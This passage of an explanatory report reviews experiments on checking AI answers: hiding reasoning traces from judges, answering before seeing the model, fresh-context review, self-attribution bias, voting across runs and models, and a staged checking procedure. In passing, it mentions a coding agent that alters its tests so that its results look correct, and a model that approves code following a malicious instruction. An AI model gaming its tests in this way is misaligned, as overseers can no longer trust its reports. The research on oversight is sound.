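The simplest way to blind a checker is to show it the question and answer without the trace. Tu and colleagues in effect tested this when they compared judge models with and without traces. On single-fact questions, the seven weaker judges agreed with the truth more often without the trace, GPT-4o did equally well either way, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with it. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, all ten judges did better without the trace. Seeing the trace lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth from 59.2% to 44.6% because the model accepted more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement fell from 84.6% to 78.4% because it rejected many more correct ones.

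Hiding the trace is therefore a sensible default for a weak judge model that marks short factual answers. For a strong judge, the better choice depends on the questions and on whether accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one. Hiding the trace should also work for people who know the answer or can look it up, since they don't need the trace to check the model's answer.

Hiding the reasoning does more harm when a checker has no other way to judge the answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answers to exam problems could barely tell right from wrong, and those who also saw the trace probably did better. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which people relied less on an AI system's wrong answers after seeing part of its solution than after seeing no explanation, and least after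 seeing the complete solution. People who check proofs or look for signs of cheating also need to see the reasoning.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Fingerprint examiners record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's. Similarly, a checker can write down their own answer before seeing the model's. Researchers call steps like this, which interrupt quick acceptance, cognitive forcing functions.

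Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them before chatbots were in common use. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the recommendation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

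| | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs prevented about a quarter of the mistaken acceptances, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that they found the ingredient in about 67% of those meals, down from 72%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

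Newer trials are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites one with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Chen and colleagues had all their participants decide before seeing Gemini's recommendation, and visible reasoning still raised agreement with it. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people recorded a guess before discussing hard questions with a chatbot, then raised the probability they gave to the chatbot's answer from about 53% to 81%. Answering first clearly did not stop people from deferring in these last two experiments, but because everyone answered first, neither can show how much more they would have deferred otherwise.

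Answering before seeing the model's answer probably protects people only to the extent that they know the subject. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study guessed correctly 55% of the time on questions with two options, so they had little reason to defend their guesses against a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, found that participants gave the system's estimates almost as much weight as their own independent estimates, and more when they were short of time. Participants who were more confident in their own judgement seemed to defer less.

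Even a poor first answer is worth recording, because it later shows how far the checker moved and what prompted the change. Investigators could reconstruct Terry Green's error partly because he had marked the latent print before he saw Mayfield's. Fernandes and colleagues hid the model's final answer behind a button so that people would form a tentative answer while reading the full trace, but nobody had to write it down and the researchers kept no record of it. They now recommend asking users for their own reasoning before showing them a trace or an answer, but have not tested this.

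### Checking a draft in a fresh context

A blind verifier does not know the first examiner's conclusion. The closest equivalent for a model is a second run that receives only the material it has to check. Chain-of-Verification, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2023, applies this to single claims. The model drafts an answer, lists questions to test its facts, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In the stricter versions, it answers the questions without access to the draft. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b wrote that the AI society AAAI had named its first fellows in 2001. To check this, a separate run would receive only the question "When did AAAI name its first fellows?"

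This can catch only the errors that a model avoids when asked the question separately. There may be many such errors, since Hu and colleagues found that small models often got a fact right when asked about it separately.

A model may also overlook an error because the error appears in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's reply and let 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning continue. One very simple item gave the answer to 1 + 1 as 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

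blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output recovered from 92% of the errors in its own solutions to school mathematics problems, and from 89% when the errors appeared in the user's message. Tsui attributes the difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models to the latter's training examples, which contain almost no phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on". Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot of non-reasoning models by 89.3% on average. But when Zhao, Hooi and Ng used the same word to lengthen reasoning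 about obscure facts, accuracy improved little.

The models could often recognise the planted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's text, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, which a new context can't supply.

Reasoning models also seldom fix their own real mistakes by rechecking in the same trace. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight of them wrote after first answering mathematics problems. More than 90% of these rechecks confirmed the answer, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many of the first answers were correct and needed no fixing, but *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked at the failures separately. Checking after the answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, all by changing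 the format. It corrected none from QwQ, another reasoning model, and led QwQ to replace three correct answers with wrong ones.

A fresh context helps more clearly when a model judges finished work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code changes and rate whether they were correct. In a new conversation where the user's message contained the code, the models almost always rated a working change higher than a failing one (an AUC of 0.99). The AUC fell to 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same reply in which it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it rated the code in its next turn, mainly because it overrated faulty code. In one security test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction.

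Ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the code to the model, another model or nobody. More reasoning did not consistently help either. A developer who wants an unbiased check therefore has to remove the original conversation, not just hide the author's name.

The benefit is less certain when the reviewer has to find errors in a whole document. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, compared with 28.3% for reviews in the original session. The fresh reviews raised fewer false alarms (3.1 per document instead of 4.2), but a score combining both measures did not differ significantly. A fresh review clearly beat a second review in the original session. Song initially reported an advantage over a single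 review in the original session too, but withdrew that claim after finding unreliable records in one run.

A new session also blinds the checker only to material that is left out of it. When Qwen3-8B judged its answers in a separate session with its own reasoning traces attached, it was no stricter than when it judged them straight after answering.

### Why several runs are not several examiners

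A developer can also ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. In tests by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, taking the majority answer from separate runs reduced wrong answers. But agreement between runs of one model is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent examiners.

Suppose a careless model and a misinformed model each get 10% of their answers wrong. The careless model makes mistakes at random, while the misinformed one has false beliefs about one question in ten and answers the rest correctly. If each model answers every question three times, the careless model will be wrong all three times on about one question in 1,000. The misinformed model will give the same wrong answer three times on one question in ten, so a checker can't use its consistency to judge whether an answer is right. Real models make both kinds of error, and a checker can't tell from three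 matching answers which kind they are looking at.

Using a different model helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Reviews by different models did overlap less. Both reviews found 37–46% of the errors that either found, compared with 52% when the same model wrote both. Also withholding the user's original request from the reviewer brought no clear benefit.

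Different models can also make the same errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one collection of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, picking randomly among the three wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, so a second model may become a less independent check as models improve.

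Disagreement between a model's answers is often more useful than agreement. In the chatbot study by Recchia and colleagues, participants answered correctly in 72 cases where the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot supported the right answer when they asked it again. In another 40, they got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. A program can look for such conflicts step by step. Hu and colleagues do this in training by rewarding steps that other attempts at the same problem support.

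### Showing both sides or neither

An explanation that argues both for and against an answer gives a reader alternatives to consider, much as an evidence line-up gives a fingerprint examiner alternatives to the suspect. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers made more correct judgements on average with these explanations than with the reasoning hidden, but the benefit depended on what they knew. The table shows the share of correct judgements.

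| Reader's view of the problem | Answer only | Full trace | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

The groups are small, so only the broad pattern deserves attention. People who already knew the answer did best with no reasoning, and everyone else did better with some. In the lower rows, the trace and the two-sided explanation gave similar results. But readers who found the two-sided explanation helpful judged correctly more often than those who didn't (64.0% against 50.9%), while readers who found the trace helpful judged correctly less often than those who didn't (55.8% against 66.7%). Readers' sense of having understood was therefore a better guide to their accuracy with the two-sided explanation than with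 the trace.

Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers mainly made people defer less to the chatbot. After talking to it, participants who read these arguments multiplied their odds on its answer by about three on average, compared with about five for those who did not. Deferring less helped when the chatbot was wrong, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate final probabilities. Two-sided arguments are probably most useful when a model is often wrong.

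A system can also leave out the arguments and prompt readers to think of their own. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were better at judging information when an AI system phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained its verdict or gave no feedback.

### One question in four stages

A checker could combine these measures in a procedure similar to linear sequential unmasking, recording a judgement at each stage before seeing more. For example, when asked what year John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, gpt-oss-20b answered 2005 after a long trace. The correct answer is 1993. The checker and the probabilities in the table are invented.

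| Stage | What the checker sees | What the checker records | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | The question | "Probably the 1990s, but I'm not sure" | Mixed results in trials with people |
| Model's answer | "2005" | 30% likely to be right | Weak judge models did better on factual answers without the trace, but results for strong ones were mixed |
| Sources | A list of fellows that gives 1993 | 1% likely to be right | Some evidence that sources expose errors, none on when to show them |
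| Trace | The model's reasoning | Still 1%, with a note that the model was guessing | Extrapolated from forensic practice |

If the checker had read the trace first, the three documents the model "recalled", including a list of fellows, would have looked like real sources. After finding the real list, the checker can see that the model never consulted any list and tried 2008 and 2004 before settling on 2005.

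Sources can also persuade people. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which providing sources made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. *Trust Me on This* (2026), which studied answers that draw on retrieved documents, found that naming the sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation did, but only on factual or technical questions. Users' trust did not always match the quality of the answers. At the third stage, the checker should therefore open the source and record what it contains, because a link alone doesn't show that the source supports the answer.

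The procedure also needs a limit on later changes, since people can drift from a recorded judgement once they see something persuasive. One possible rule would let checkers lower their estimate freely after reading the trace, but raise it only if the trace points to something they can verify. This matters most when the search for sources fails. A checker who had found no list of fellows would still be at 30% when they started reading the trace, and could not go higher until one of the three "recalled" documents was found.

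That rule is extrapolated from the limits Dror and colleagues proposed for fingerprint examiners. None of the experiments described here ran all four stages together or compared different orders. For a mathematics problem, the trace should probably come right after the model's answer, because the derivation is the main evidence.

### What the stages cost

The full procedure takes too long for most questions. In Recchia and colleagues' later study, participants spent about 20 minutes per answer on research alone. A fresh review by a model takes one extra session, and a vote over 15 runs uses 15 times as much computation as a single answer. An organisation could reserve the full sequence for answers that would do serious harm if wrong, much as the FBI reserves blind verification mainly for cases with a single conclusion.

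Users may also resist. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when using the designs they trusted and preferred, so a company that picks a design by user ratings could easily drop one that works. The benefits were uneven. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of people who chose the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance, though both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient.

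If the checker sees the trace only after judging the answer, evidence of faulty or dishonest reasoning is useful only if the checker goes on to read it, and someone who has already confirmed an answer has little reason to. A coding agent that altered its tests could also pass the early stages, because its reported result would look correct. One solution would be for one person to judge the answer without the trace while a separate overseer reads every trace only for signs of cheating. This arrangement resembles the use of case managers in forensics, but it too is an extrapolation.

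Some checkers have no knowledge to record at the first stage, and they should be free to write "I don't know". Explaining a claim tends to make people believe it, so a checker who has to justify a guess may become attached to it. Checkers who don't know the answer can still rely on sources when the question is about an award or a date. If no published source answers the question, they have only the model's answer and its trace. Hiding the trace would then leave them little more than the model's general record of accuracy to judge the answer by.
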